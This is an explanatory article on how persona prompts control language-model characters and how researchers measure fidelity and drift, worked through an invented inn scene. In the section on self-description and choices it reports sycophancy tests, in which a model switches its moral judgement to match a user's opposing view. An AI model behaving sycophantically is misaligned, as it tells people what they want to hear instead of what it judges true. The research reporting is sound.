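# Simulated characters in language models: how well persona prompts control them and how their behaviour drifts

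## What is a simulated character, and what does its author control?

A simulated character is a real or invented person whose words and actions are written by a language model. The model works from a persona prompt, a description in ordinary language of who the character is and how they behave, which can run from a few lines to a few pages. Whoever writes the prompt is the character's author only in a limited sense, because the model writes nearly everything the character says.

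Such characters appear in games and interactive fiction, and some serve as companions. Social scientists use them as stand-ins for survey respondents or as the inhabitants of small artificial societies. *Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts simulations of human roles into social experiments, games and negotiation. Developers have characters talk to one another to produce training conversations for chatbots, and use characters to test other software. *OPEN-THEATRE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system for interactive drama on ten simulated players, ranging from cooperative to aggressive. The test set-up in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) includes a persona prompt for a suspicious, impatient player whose task is to make an interactive story contradict itself.

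### How a model plays a part

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), written P(next token | all tokens so far). Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use this procedure to explain how a model plays a character. When a text opens with a description of someone and then turns into dialogue, the most plausible continuation is a line that such a person might say.

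The context is all the text the model receives when it writes its next reply. It usually begins with a system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation, which usually includes the persona prompt. The turns so far come next, each one an utterance by one speaker. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer's software resends the whole conversation with every request. A feature in beta lets Anthropic's servers keep the history for a few minutes between requests. Either way, the model writes each reply afresh from the context.

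If the author leaves out a detail, such as the character's birthplace, the character has none until somebody asks, and from then on it is whatever the model wrote. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object does not settle on one at the start. Each answer only has to fit the earlier answers, and if the player gives up and has the program generate the final reply twice, it may name two different objects. Shanahan and colleagues therefore compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor who has studied a role. They also point out a simple fix, which is to have the model record its choice in a hidden monologue. Current models that reason in private before they answer can do this if the software keeps the reasoning in the context.

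That account deals with models that have only been trained to predict text. Most models that play characters today have also gone through post-training, which makes them helpful and harmless assistants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe both phases in terms of characters. To predict novels, interviews and forum threads, a model has to learn to simulate the people in them. Post-training then draws out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this picture is, but it fits what a user sees. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, identify a model's default behaviour, which is how it behaves with no persona prompt, with that helpful Assistant.

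A persona prompt is therefore given to a model that already has its own dispositions. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that these dispositions persist under every persona a model takes on. To expose them, they remove a character's personality partway through a story, keep only its name, location and memories of events, and have the model choose again at the same point in the story. The model's default character, the Assistant, can also shift. In a summary of the research on the Assistant, Anthropic describes the models it studied as only loosely tethered to that character, and found that some ordinary conversations draw them away from it.

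An author can also train a character into a model. In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) did this for nine figures, including Beethoven and Cleopatra. They trained a separate copy of a small model for each figure, using between one and two thousand written scenes. A persona prompt needs no training, and its author can change it in a minute, so it has become the usual way to make a character.

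### Three characters at an inn

Take an invented scene with a suspicious innkeeper, a soldier who boasts and is secretly a coward, and a healer who believes whatever people tell her. The innkeeper's persona prompt, about 120 tokens long, might read:

> You keep the inn at the river crossing. Thieves robbed you twice last winter, and you think a guest unbolted the back door for them. You trust nobody who arrives after dark. You ask strangers where they came from and who can vouch for them, and you want coins on the counter before you pour. You speak in short, dry sentences and never flatter. Tonight you want to find out who unbolted that door. A guest can win you over, but it takes several weeks.

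Besides facts such as the robbery, a character has limits to what they know. These are harder to write down because a model's training text covers far more than any one character could know. The checklist in *EvolvingWorld* (2026) rules out an ordinary farmer who discusses advanced magical theory, and Shao and colleagues want an ancient Roman to be baffled by a request for computer code. *Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler case from the Sherlock Holmes stories, in which Inspector Lestrade confirms a correct deduction that Holmes made when Lestrade was not in the room.

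The short, dry sentences fix the innkeeper's voice. Tang and colleagues warn that a fixed profile can flatten a voice into a single manner, whereas Holmes is an excited experimenter in his first chapter and a composed reasoner moments later. The innkeeper's distrust is a trait, so the model has to work out how a distrustful person behaves. The detail about coins on the counter specifies her conduct, which leaves much less open. Earlier guidance from Anthropic recommended both kinds of detail, first describing the character's personality, background and quirks, then listing likely situations with the expected response to each. The prompt also gives the innkeeper a goal for the evening, and its last sentence limits how far and how fast she may change, which authors easily forget to specify.

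The scene starts when the soldier comes in and boasts that he once held a bridge alone. Suppose that every turn takes 80 tokens and that the three characters speak in a fixed order: soldier, innkeeper, healer. For her first reply, the innkeeper's model receives her persona prompt followed by one boast. After turn 40, it receives the same persona prompt followed by the soldier's tales of the bridge, a siege, a lost medal and ten or so other things, along with the healer's delighted replies and thirteen of the innkeeper's own.

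| Text in the innkeeper's context | After turn 1 | After turn 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Her persona prompt | 120 tokens (60%) | 120 tokens (3.6%) |
| The soldier's lines | 80 tokens (40%) | 1,120 tokens (33.7%) |
| The healer's lines | none | 1,040 tokens (31.3%) |
| Her own earlier lines | none | 1,040 tokens (31.3%) |
| Total | 200 tokens | 3,320 tokens |

After n turns, the description makes up 120 / (120 + 80n) of the text. Its share falls below half after the second turn and to 13% after the tenth. By turn 40, about two thirds of the text comes from the other two characters.

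The description's share of the text does not measure its influence on the character. A model does not weigh all tokens equally, and post-training teaches it to treat a system prompt as an instruction. Zhang and colleagues interviewed their characters at five points in each story, in side conversations kept out of the story itself. At the last interview, the answers still matched the character descriptions, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100 and a median change of zero. But as the description's share falls, there is more other material for the next line to agree with. Shanahan and colleagues write that the conversation extends or overwrites the necessarily brief description at the start. If the model once has the innkeeper laugh at the siege, that laugh stays in the context as an example of how she behaves.

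An author has some control over this part of the text too. According to Anthropic's guide, developers can write earlier replies themselves, such as a few sample lines for the innkeeper. On most current Claude models, they can also insert a new system message partway through the conversation, with the same authority as the one at the top.

### One writer for the whole cast, or one agent for each character

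There are two ways to simulate the inn scene. In the first, a single model reads all three descriptions and writes the whole scene. In the second, each character is a separate agent, which is a model run in a loop that observes, speaks or acts as that character alone. The innkeeper's agent is given only her description, and it receives what the soldier and the healer say as input.

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared one model writing both sides of a conversation with separate agents each playing one side. They used the same social scenes for both methods and ran 450 simulations for each model and method. Haggles over second-hand goods ended in a sale 94% of the time when one model wrote both sides, but 30% of the time between separate agents, who did not know each other's target price. In another task, two strangers at a party had to discover a friend they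 had in common. The right name came up 13% of the way through the conversation on average when one model wrote both sides, and 39% of the way through with separate agents. The single model had both lists of friends in its context, so its characters could "guess" the name without first finding out whom the other knew.

Access to secrets explains only part of the gap. Zhou and colleagues also ran separate agents that could read each other's private goals. These agents did about as well as the single writer at finding a mutual friend, but stayed well behind it in haggling. A single writer apparently also steers its characters towards agreement. Separate agents picked up this habit when trained on scenes by a single writer, and closed 93% of their sales. The models were GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, both long out of date, so the percentages would probably differ today, but a single writer can still read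 every character's private goals, which separate agents normally can't.

The single writer gives an author stronger control over the plot than over each character. It can reveal the soldier's cowardice at the right moment because it works from both the secret and the ending. Xu and colleagues had a judge model, a language model that rates another model's output, score both arrangements from 1 to 5 on three adapted stories. Without any added memory system, separate agents under a directing model scored 4.6 for keeping the personalities distinct and consistent, against 3.5 for the single writer. The agents scored lower on coordination (3.3 against 4.4) and on keeping to the plot (3.7 against 4.3), and they needed 3.4 model calls per turn instead of one. A compromise, in which a director guides one model that acts for the whole cast, scored 4.1 for personalities, 4.5 for coordination and 4.0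 for plot, with two calls per turn. These ratings all come from one judge model, so the gaps of a full point are more reliable than the small ones.

When each character is a separate agent, the author decides what each one knows, which model plays it, who speaks when and who hears what. If the soldier's cowardice appears only in his persona prompt, the innkeeper can learn of it only from what the soldier says or does. Such secrets are less secure with famous characters, because the model may have seen the whole book in training. Tang and colleagues asked characters from eight novels about facts those characters could not have known. A model with no added memory correctly declined to answer 38% of the time. A memory system that recorded which character could know which fact raised this to 81%.

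An author who uses separate agents gives up control over the input. Every line from the soldier enters the innkeeper's context, and the author wrote none of them. Published work does not always make clear which arrangement it used. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of Generative Agents, a well-known 2023 simulation of daily life, to find that one model wrote both sides of a conversation in its first version.

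### Controllability, fidelity and drift

Controllability is how reliably a change in the description produces the intended change in behaviour. To test it, the author rewrites the innkeeper as a trusting woman, runs the scene again and checks whether she now pours before seeing a coin. Fidelity is how closely behaviour at a given moment matches the description, and a single run is enough to judge it.

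A high fidelity score alone is poor evidence of control, because a character can show high fidelity even when its description has little effect on the model's behaviour. The gullible healer may be an example, since an agreeable assistant with no persona prompt might also believe the soldier. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect at 3,846 decisions in 40 stories, played by six models. They sorted each action into one of five grades of forcefulness, from giving way to crossing a line. On about three decisions in four, the model without its persona already chose a grade that the persona allowed. The persona changed the grade in the direction it called for on fewer than one decision in five. Two quite different actions can share a grade, so the description may have affected behaviour more than these figures show.

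A character drifts when its behaviour moves away from its description over successive turns, without the author intending it. An innkeeper who is chatty and trusting from her first line, contrary to her description, has low fidelity but has not drifted. The scoring guide in *DynSess* (2026) defines drift more narrowly, as a character fitting its persona early on and then fading into a generic AI tone. Characters can also drift in other directions, such as when the innkeeper picks up the soldier's swagger.

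The author's intention belongs in the definition because characters in stories are often supposed to change. *Evolving Agents* (2024) describes a system whose character-growth component rewrites a character's description after each simulated day. One young man absorbed in technology comes to care about his health after talking with a friend. *ArcANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests for intended change directly by asking a character the same question at different stages of a novel. When a former bully asks Harry Potter for help, he should refuse early in the series, hesitate in the middle and accept late on. All six models tested scored highest when given an outline of the character's development up to the current chapter, beating the next best kind of background material by 2.2 to 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. The scoring guide in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) rates stability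 of identity, personality and values separately from emotional development and relationships, so a character can grow fond of someone without losing marks for stability.

Suppose the innkeeper pours the soldier a free drink at turn 41. Under the persona prompt above, this is drift, because she needs weeks to warm to a guest. If the prompt said instead that she softens towards anyone who makes her laugh, the same drink after the same forty turns would be development. Nobody can tell drift from development by reading the transcript alone, so an author who wants to detect drift has to write down beforehand which changes are allowed.

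## How can one tell whether a character is still in character?

An author who has written down what the innkeeper is like and how far she may change still has to check her behaviour against that description. Reading the transcript is enough for one scene, but researchers who compare several models over hundreds of conversations need scores. They give the character a questionnaire, have someone rate its behaviour, ask it the same question at intervals, or look for contradictions in its lines. These methods can give different results for the same character because each measures something different.

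### Asking the character

A researcher can get a self-report from a character by adding a questionnaire to the context, usually with a fixed scale for the answers, and having the model respond as the character. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play characters with strong, moderate or weak signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each character described a working day and filled in a 12-item clinical scale that runs from 0 to 36.

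The characters with strong signs gave themselves 29.0 points on average and those with weak signs 1.2, so the descriptions clearly affected the scores. But the description is in the context when the model fills in the scale, so a character can report that it is forgetful, as its persona prompt says, without having forgotten anything.

Three judge models that had not seen the persona prompts then rated the accounts of the working day, using the observer's version of the same scale. They gave the strong cases 20.0 points, nine fewer than the characters gave themselves. The gap was widest for models with no persona prompt, which scored 14.7 on the self-report and 2.2 with the observers. As Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out, real adults with ADHD and the people who know them also agree only moderately, so a gap does not by itself mean the simulation is faulty. But a questionnaire cannot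 replace observing how the character behaves. In longer conversations, the self-reports stayed level while the observer ratings fell.

Earlier answers can also influence later ones. Once the innkeeper has called herself distrustful in item 3, that answer is in her context for item 4. The framework in *CAPE* (2025) keeps earlier questions and answers in the conversation history to study this effect. It also repeats the questionnaire with changes that shouldn't matter, such as reworded items or reordered answer options, and measures how similar the answers are across runs. If the innkeeper becomes trusting when the order of the options changes, her answers are poor evidence of any stable trait.

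### Rating its conduct

An observer rating comes from a person or model that reads the transcript without seeing the persona prompt, because a rater who knows the description can read it into almost any line. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the judge model did see the description, which was of a student who likes to learn alone and asks for silent time to think. When the student asked an ordinary question about how the myelin sheath affects nerve signals, the judge accepted it as typical of a solitary learner actively seeking knowledge, though the same reasoning would fit almost any student's question.

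A blind rater can only say how distrustful the innkeeper seems, and the researcher has to compare that with the description afterwards. The rater will also miss a wrong detail, such as an innkeeper who pours before she sees the coins, unless the scale covers it. A judge has to know the character to catch such errors. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had a judge model score each reply from 1 to 5 on three points: agreement with the character's background, faithfulness to its style, and the absence of remarks that break the role, such as a mention of being a language model.

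### One question at successive turns

A probe is a fixed question that the researcher asks the character at several points in a conversation. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, used three probes, about the character's values, how it copes with stress and its motivation. They collected an answer to each, A0, before the conversation began. To repeat a question at turn t, their software made a separate call to the model with the same persona prompt and the conversation so far, then stored the answer as At. The questions and answers were not added to the conversation itself, so they could not influence the character.

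To compare the two answers, Luo and Laban used text embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and its training gives texts of similar meaning similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow from a common starting point. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With E(A) for the embedding of an answer, the measure is:

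drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A0), E(At))

Cosine distance runs from 0 (the same direction) to 2 (opposite directions). Suppose an embedding has only three numbers. The innkeeper's answer gives (3, 4, 0) before the scene, (4, 3, 0) at turn 10, and (0, 4, 3) at turn 40. The cosine is the sum of the products of matching numbers, divided by the product of the two arrows' lengths. All three arrows have length 5, since 3² + 4² = 5².

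- Turn 10: cos = (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96, so drift = 0.04.
- Turn 40: cos = (3×0 + 4×4 + 0×3) / (5×5) = 16/25 = 0.64, so drift = 0.36.

A drift of 0.36 means little on its own. Two answers that make the same point in different words also lie some way apart, and Luo and Laban have to assume that rewording barely changes an embedding. The measure can also miss a real change. "I trust nobody" and "I trust everybody" share a subject and most of their words, so their embeddings may be close. The distance also doesn't show how the character has changed. The innkeeper might have become a cheerful assistant or a second braggart. And because drift is measured from the first answer, a character that the model got wrong from the start can score a perfect 0.

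### Three measures of consistency

Abdulhai and colleagues wanted scores that a judge model could produce without human help, partly to use them in training. In their formulas, P is the description, r₁ to r_T are the character's lines, and J(x, y) is the judge's output, which is 1 if y is consistent with x and 0 if not.

- Prompt-to-line consistency = (1/T) × Σ J(P, r_t), summed over all lines.
- Line-to-line consistency = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ min J(r_i, r_t), summed from the second line on, with the minimum taken over all earlier lines r_i.
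- Q&A consistency = (1/(T×K)) × Σ J(a_k, â_t,k), summed over all T turns and K questions.

Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the description, with the judge reading each line without the rest of the conversation. For line-to-line consistency, the judge reads the conversation but not the description, and lists any earlier lines by the same speaker that clash with the new one. The score takes the minimum over earlier lines, so a single clash is enough to fail a line. For Q&A consistency, the judge writes five multiple-choice questions from the description, with correct answers a_k. The character answers them as the conversation proceeds (â_t,k), and the score is the share of correct answers. This measure is a self-report, because the character can see its description when it answers.

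Five results from the paper, all averages over many conversations, show how far the measures can diverge:

| Model and role | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, open conversation | 0.619 | 0.992 | 0.752 |
| Llama 8B, student | 0.824 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| Gemma 2B, student | 0.511 | 0.928 | 0.870 |
| Llama 70B, therapy patient | 0.639 | 0.891 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3 32B, therapy patient | 0.459 | 0.892 | 0.767 |

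In open conversation, almost every line from Llama 8B agreed with the character's earlier lines, yet nearly four in ten failed the comparison with the character's description. One published conversation shows how this happens. According to his description, Ethan grew up in a small town in Wisconsin and works as a sustainability coordinator at a brewery. In his first line, he says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works for a search-and-rescue charity. His later lines build on that false one, which is still in the context. He recalls a rescue on a cliff, explains how he joined the charity and talks about its work with local communities. None of this clearly contradicts his earlier lines, so his line-to-line score should be close to 1, even though the life he describes doesn't match his description.

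Even comparing each line with the character's description misses some of these failures. The judge failed Ethan's first two lines and passed the other three, for a score of 0.6. Read alone, a line about five years with a conservation charity suits a man who cares about the environment. A reader needs the rest of the conversation to see that this is the charity he is not supposed to work for.

An average also doesn't show when a character's errors occurred. Deborah, a character from West Virginia, scored 0.4 in another conversation. Her first two lines fit her description. In the other three, she repeated her partner's sentence about the parks of Duluth, a city that is not part of her life story. Deborah drifted, whereas Ethan was wrong from the start, and a reader can distinguish the two cases only by looking at the verdicts in order of turn.

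Over long conversations with Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, prompt-to-line consistency gradually fell but line-to-line consistency rose, even though each new line had more earlier ones to clash with. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that lines which depart from the description tend to agree with one another, and they consider the line-to-line score less reliable on its own. The judge may also miss more clashes when it has a longer transcript to search.

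### Compared with what?

Ethan passes or fails depending on whether the standard is his own first line or his description. A third possible standard is the model's default behaviour. Here is how four versions of the innkeeper would fare over 40 turns:

| The innkeeper's conduct | Compared with her description | Compared with her first turns | Compared with the model's default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrustful throughout | Fits | Unchanged | Distinct |
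| Warm and trusting throughout | Does not fit | Unchanged | Close |
| Distrustful, then boastful like the soldier | Stops fitting | Changed | Still distinct |
| Distrustful, then warm and trusting | Stops fitting | Changed | Becomes close |

Only the character's description can serve as a standard for fidelity, but somebody has to interpret it, and a short description leaves much open. It is easier to compare later turns with the first ones, but this works only if the model got the character right at the beginning. Comparing a character that has changed with the model's default behaviour can show whether it is falling back into the ordinary assistant.

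Luz de Araujo and colleagues applied two of these standards to the same conversations. They interviewed fictional characters such as Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* and scored the answers on the Big Five, a standard set of five broad personality traits. Some characters had spent the conversation answering questions about themselves, and others had handled ordinary requests for recipes or travel plans. The second group scored significantly closer to the plain assistant, the model's default, but at most points the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they matched the characters' reference profiles. Both results can be true because a character whose profile already lies near the default on some trait can move towards the default without losing accuracy. A researcher who made only the second comparison would have concluded that the kind of conversation hardly mattered to personality.

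### Can one trust the judge models?

Most of these scores depend on a judge model, and the usual check is to see how far it agrees with people or with other judges. Plain percentages can mislead here, because two raters who nearly always give the same answer will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. In a check by Luo and Laban, two people read 200 conversations and marked those in which a speaker had slipped into the partner's role. They agreed on 92% of the conversations. The reported kappa of 0.72 implies that the agreement expected by chance was about 71%, since (0.92 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.72.

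Luz de Araujo and colleagues report an overall kappa of 0.65 between their judge model and one of the researchers, who rated 250 items, but agreement varied widely by task. Kappa was 0.96 for spotting refusals, 0.44 for choosing the better of two answers to a question about the character, and 0.12 for choosing between answers to general requests, where both were often equally good. On the fidelity ratings, the judge model and the researcher gave the same score 64% of the time and came within one point 94% of the time. One-point errors largely cancel out over hundreds of replies if they go in both directions, but not if the judge model consistently scores some kinds of reply higher, for instance lively ones.

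Human ratings are not a firm standard either. Abdulhai and colleagues had thirty people rate lines for consistency and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which can be used for more than two raters. Their tables give an average of 0.30 among the people and 0.55 between the people and the judge, while the text gives 0.06 and 0.40. In both sets of figures, people agreed with one another less than with the judge. If people differ this much over whether a line is in character, agreement with them is a weak test of a judge.

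Some of the judge's errors are more basic. Abdulhai and colleagues told it to answer YES when a line contradicts the description. In one student's conversation, it wrote three times that a line fit the description but still answered YES. The printed score for that conversation is 0.4, which is the score you get by counting all three lines as contradictions.

For scales with many points, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the transcripts rather than from the raters. In the version that Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used, with V for variance:

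ICC = V(transcripts) / (V(transcripts) + V(raters) + V(error))

V(raters) is high when one judge is stricter than another, and V(error) covers the remaining disagreement. The three judges' agreement was 0.90 on the single accounts of a working day. In conversations, it was 0.83 at turn 6, 0.75 at turn 12 and 0.69 at turn 18. The decline is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (0.51 to 0.92 at turn 6 and 0.32 to 0.84 at turn 18).

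The ICC can also fall without the judges getting worse. Suppose the variance between transcripts is 50 and the judges' disagreement adds 10, so the ICC is 50/60, or 0.83. If the characters become more alike and the variance between transcripts drops to 30, the ICC falls to 30/40, or 0.75, even though the judges disagree no more than before. The average ratings of the strong, moderate and weak cases did move closer together over the conversations, which probably explains part of the decline.

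The judges could agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. The three models have similar training, so they may make the same errors about how ADHD looks, and they also played some of the characters. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues therefore had five psychologists rate 20 of the single accounts without knowing which persona had produced each. The psychologists' average ratings agreed closely with the judges' (ICC 0.95, interval 0.57 to 0.99). This is good evidence that the judges can distinguish a strong case from a weak one in a short text. But the sample ranged from weak signs to strong ones, and such a wide spread makes a high ICC easier to reach. The psychologists rated none of the 18-turn conversations, where the judges have to detect a smaller change within one character.

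An author can easily test a judge by replacing four of ten innkeeper lines with lines that the same model wrote without her persona prompt, then checking whether the score drops.

### When the subject changes

Suppose the soldier stops boasting at turn 20 and asks about the road north. The innkeeper gives him directions, and a rater looking for distrust finds less of it. The innkeeper may be as distrustful as ever, but the new subject gives her little occasion to show it. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues give this as a possible reason why their observer ratings fell. Two other possible reasons they give are that the characters' conversation partner was neutral and gave them little to react to, and that the judges may have treated longer transcripts differently, for example by averaging over more text. Showing the judges only the latest six turns each time would control for the length of the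 text, but not for the change of subject.

A character may answer differently later in a conversation because the subject has changed. To rule this out, researchers have to ask the same test questions throughout. Luz de Araujo and colleagues generated conversations of more than 100 rounds and chose ten evenly spaced points in each, starting before the first round. At every point they asked the character the same set of test questions, each in its own copy of the conversation so far.

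They also ran each conversation twice, with the user's messages in a different order each time, to avoid mistaking the effect of a late topic for an effect of length. Finally, they gave the model the same messages and test questions without a persona prompt. If its answers get worse by as much as they do with the prompt, the long context is probably affecting the model in general rather than the persona.

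Repeating a question during a conversation helps detect drift only if the right answer stays the same. One of the probe questions in *SPASM* is about which values guide the character's decisions "in this situation". If the conversation has moved from a debt to a divorce, a faithful character may well answer differently, and the formula will count the difference as drift. A better question for the innkeeper would be what a stranger must do before she pours him a drink, since the answer in her persona prompt is the same at turn 40 as at turn 1.

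## How far does a written description decide what a character says and does?

When a character produces its first text, the context contains little besides the persona prompt. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues measured the prompt's effect at that point in the larger of their two experiments, in which the ADHD characters each gave a single account of a working day. They used three wordings of each of the three descriptions and ran every version 50 times on each of the seven models. They also ran each model 50 times with no persona prompt. A few runs failed, which left 3,473 accounts.

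### What share of the score comes from the description?

The researchers treated every score as a sum:

score = overall average + effect of the persona + effect of the model + effect of the wording + remainder

The remainder covers differences between repeated runs and anything else the other terms leave out. Fitting this equation to all the scores gives the share of their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that each term accounts for. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports and 89.5% in observer ratings. The choice of model accounted for 0.3% and 2.6%, respectively, and the wording for 0.5% and 0.6%.

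By this measure, the description accounted for nearly all the variation in scores, though the percentage also depends on how far apart the personas are. The three personas' self-reports averaged 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0 points on the 36-point scale. These averages have a variance of 131, while scores for the same persona have an average variance of only 8. The persona therefore accounts for 131 / (131 + 8), or 94%, of the total. The published figure is slightly different because it also includes the runs without a persona prompt.

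If we compare only the moderate and strong cases, the variance between the averages drops to 27.6, and the variance within a persona is 11.3, so the share falls to 71%. For the observer ratings, the same calculation gives about 30%, because the two averages (15.6 and 20.0) are close together. The characters' behaviour is the same in both calculations, and only the choice of cases has changed. The descriptions separated strong cases from weak ones almost perfectly, but someone who read the accounts would often confuse a moderate case with a strong one.

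The task also gave every character a chance to show its symptoms, because it covered a typical working day from start to finish and invited moments of distraction and frustration.

### Adverbs, numbers and paraphrases

The three wordings were supposed to mean the same thing. One used adverbs of frequency, one rated the characteristics from 1 to 7, and one paraphrased and reordered the text. For the innkeeper, the first might read "She often asks strangers who can vouch for them", and the second might read "Asks strangers who can vouch for them: 5 out of 7".

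| Form of description | Moderate: self-report | Moderate: observers | Strong: self-report | Strong: observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | 21.1 | 17.6 | 28.2 | 19.9 |
| Paraphrase | 19.3 | 15.9 | 28.6 | 19.4 |
| Numbers | 15.1 | 13.4 | 30.1 | 20.7 |

A moderate character rated itself six points higher, a sixth of the whole scale, when its description used adverbs instead of numbers. The wording effect is still only 0.5% because the equation gives each wording a single effect for all personas. Numbers lowered the scores of moderate characters and raised those of strong ones, so the two effects partly cancel, and much of the difference is counted in the remainder.

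Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest that an extreme description gives the model a clear anchor, while a moderate one leaves room for interpretation. The spread of the self-report scores fits this, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points for moderate characters, 2.6 for strong ones and 1.5 for weak ones. Nobody has fixed how many points "moderate" should be worth, so none of the three forms is the accurate one. An author who wants a mildly suspicious innkeeper has to test a description and adjust it according to how she behaves.

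### Nine levels of a trait

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, tried to set a personality trait to any of nine levels. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They used 104 adjectives that mark the high or low end of a Big Five trait, such as "talkative" and "silent" for extraversion. Qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" gave the nine levels. Each persona prompt also included a few biographical details, such as a favourite holiday. The model then rated 300 statements about itself, each in a separate call so that no answer could influence another.

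In eleven of the twelve models tested, the scores followed the requested levels closely, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. A rank correlation is 1 if every higher level brings a higher score, however small the increase, so it doesn't show how far the scores moved. Scores ran from 1 to 5, so those from the lowest and highest prompts could differ by at most 4 points. The difference averaged 3.67 in the best model, the largest version of Google's Flan-PaLM, and 0.78 in the weakest, a small model from Mistral.

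Control weakened when the prompt set all five traits to an extreme at once. In the smallest Flan-PaLM, typical agreeableness scores ranged from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set only agreeableness, but from 2.88 to 3.52 when it set the other four traits too. The two best models still moved each trait by at least 2.5 points on average. This test is more relevant to an author, because the innkeeper is suspicious, curt and careful with money all at once. The newest model tested was GPT-4o. Larger models generally did better, so current ones can probably handle more traits together.

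Questionnaires only show what a character says about itself, so Serapio-García and colleagues also had four models write social media posts as the same 2,250 characters. Software that estimates personality from text rated the posts. Correlations between the requested trait levels and these ratings averaged 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model. The characters' questionnaire scores correlated with the ratings of their posts at 0.67, compared with 0.38 for people.

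That comparison favours the models, because people post about whatever happened to them that day, whereas a character's answers and posts both come from the same short list of adjectives. Extremely neurotic characters, for example, often used the words "depressed", "stressed" and "nervous" in their posts. Software that works only from the text may give a high rating to a model that merely paraphrases its description.

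### From self-description to choices

The accounts, questionnaires and posts all ask a character to talk about itself. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave twelve models tasks in which they had to choose or judge something:

- **Risk:** the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones cost points.
- **Social bias:** it matches names from two social groups with good or bad words.
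- **Honesty:** it answers factual questions, says how confident it is, and rates its confidence again on review.
- **Sycophancy:** it judges a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposite opinion. Switching sides counts as sycophantic.

Han and colleagues first ran the tasks with ordinary system prompts. They checked whether a model's self-reported traits were related to its choices in the same direction as in human studies, for example whether higher extraversion went with more risk-taking. The direction matched 45% to 62% of the time, depending on the trait, where chance would give 50%. Among the models, only the largest Qwen, at 82%, was clearly better than chance.

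This evidence is weaker than it looks because the trait scores varied so little within one model. Only three ordinary system prompts, three randomness settings and three repeats could change them, so a link between traits and choices would have been hard to detect. The ADHD experiment avoided this problem by using personas at both ends of the scale.

In the second test, Han and colleagues used three established forms of persona prompt to describe a character as either agreeable or self-regulated. They then tried to tell from a model's self-reports and behaviour whether it had received the description. The self-reports were enough to tell. In the example they highlight, an agreeableness self-rating one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the agreeable persona was present by about 50. The same increase in sycophancy raised those odds by about 3%, which is indistinguishable from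 no effect. Across the three forms of prompt, sycophancy was at best a weak sign of the agreeable persona, and risk-taking never indicated the self-regulated one.

Han and colleagues' result agrees with the story experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which a persona rarely shifted a character's actions in the intended direction. But Han and colleagues tried personas on only two of their tasks, which they chose because the earlier results on those tasks were the most puzzling. The models were also from the GPT-4o generation and did not reason before answering.

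The descriptions also consisted of trait words, but a warm, cooperative person may well stick to a moral judgement when somebody disagrees. Han and colleagues expected otherwise because agreeable people conform more on average. A prompt that says "you give way when a guest contradicts you" would specify the behaviour itself, as the innkeeper's prompt does with the coins on the counter. The experiment does not show how well models follow that kind of description.

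### The same character in five kinds of text

The self-regulated persona also had side effects. It raised self-reported conscientiousness even more than it raised self-regulation, and it lowered agreeableness and openness. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) studied such side effects in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*. They described characters by mood, occupation, personality or politics, and gave each description to five open models. Each character answered surveys, wrote an 800-word personal story and 20 Facebook posts, answered single questions, and had a short chat with another model. A judge model classified every text on all four dimensions, including those the prompt had not mentioned.

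To measure how consistent the labels were, Reusens and colleagues used entropy. If P(x) is the share of texts with label x, and n is the number of possible labels:

entropy = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log n

Suppose the judge labels ten texts by a character that is meant to be sad. The entropy is 0 if all ten are labelled sad, 0.47 if nine are labelled sad and one happy, and 1 if there are five of each. Entropy measures consistency rather than fidelity to the description, because the character would also score 0 if all ten texts were labelled happy. Reusens and colleagues therefore looked at the labels too, and found that the models mostly followed their instructions but had trouble with careless and antagonistic characters.

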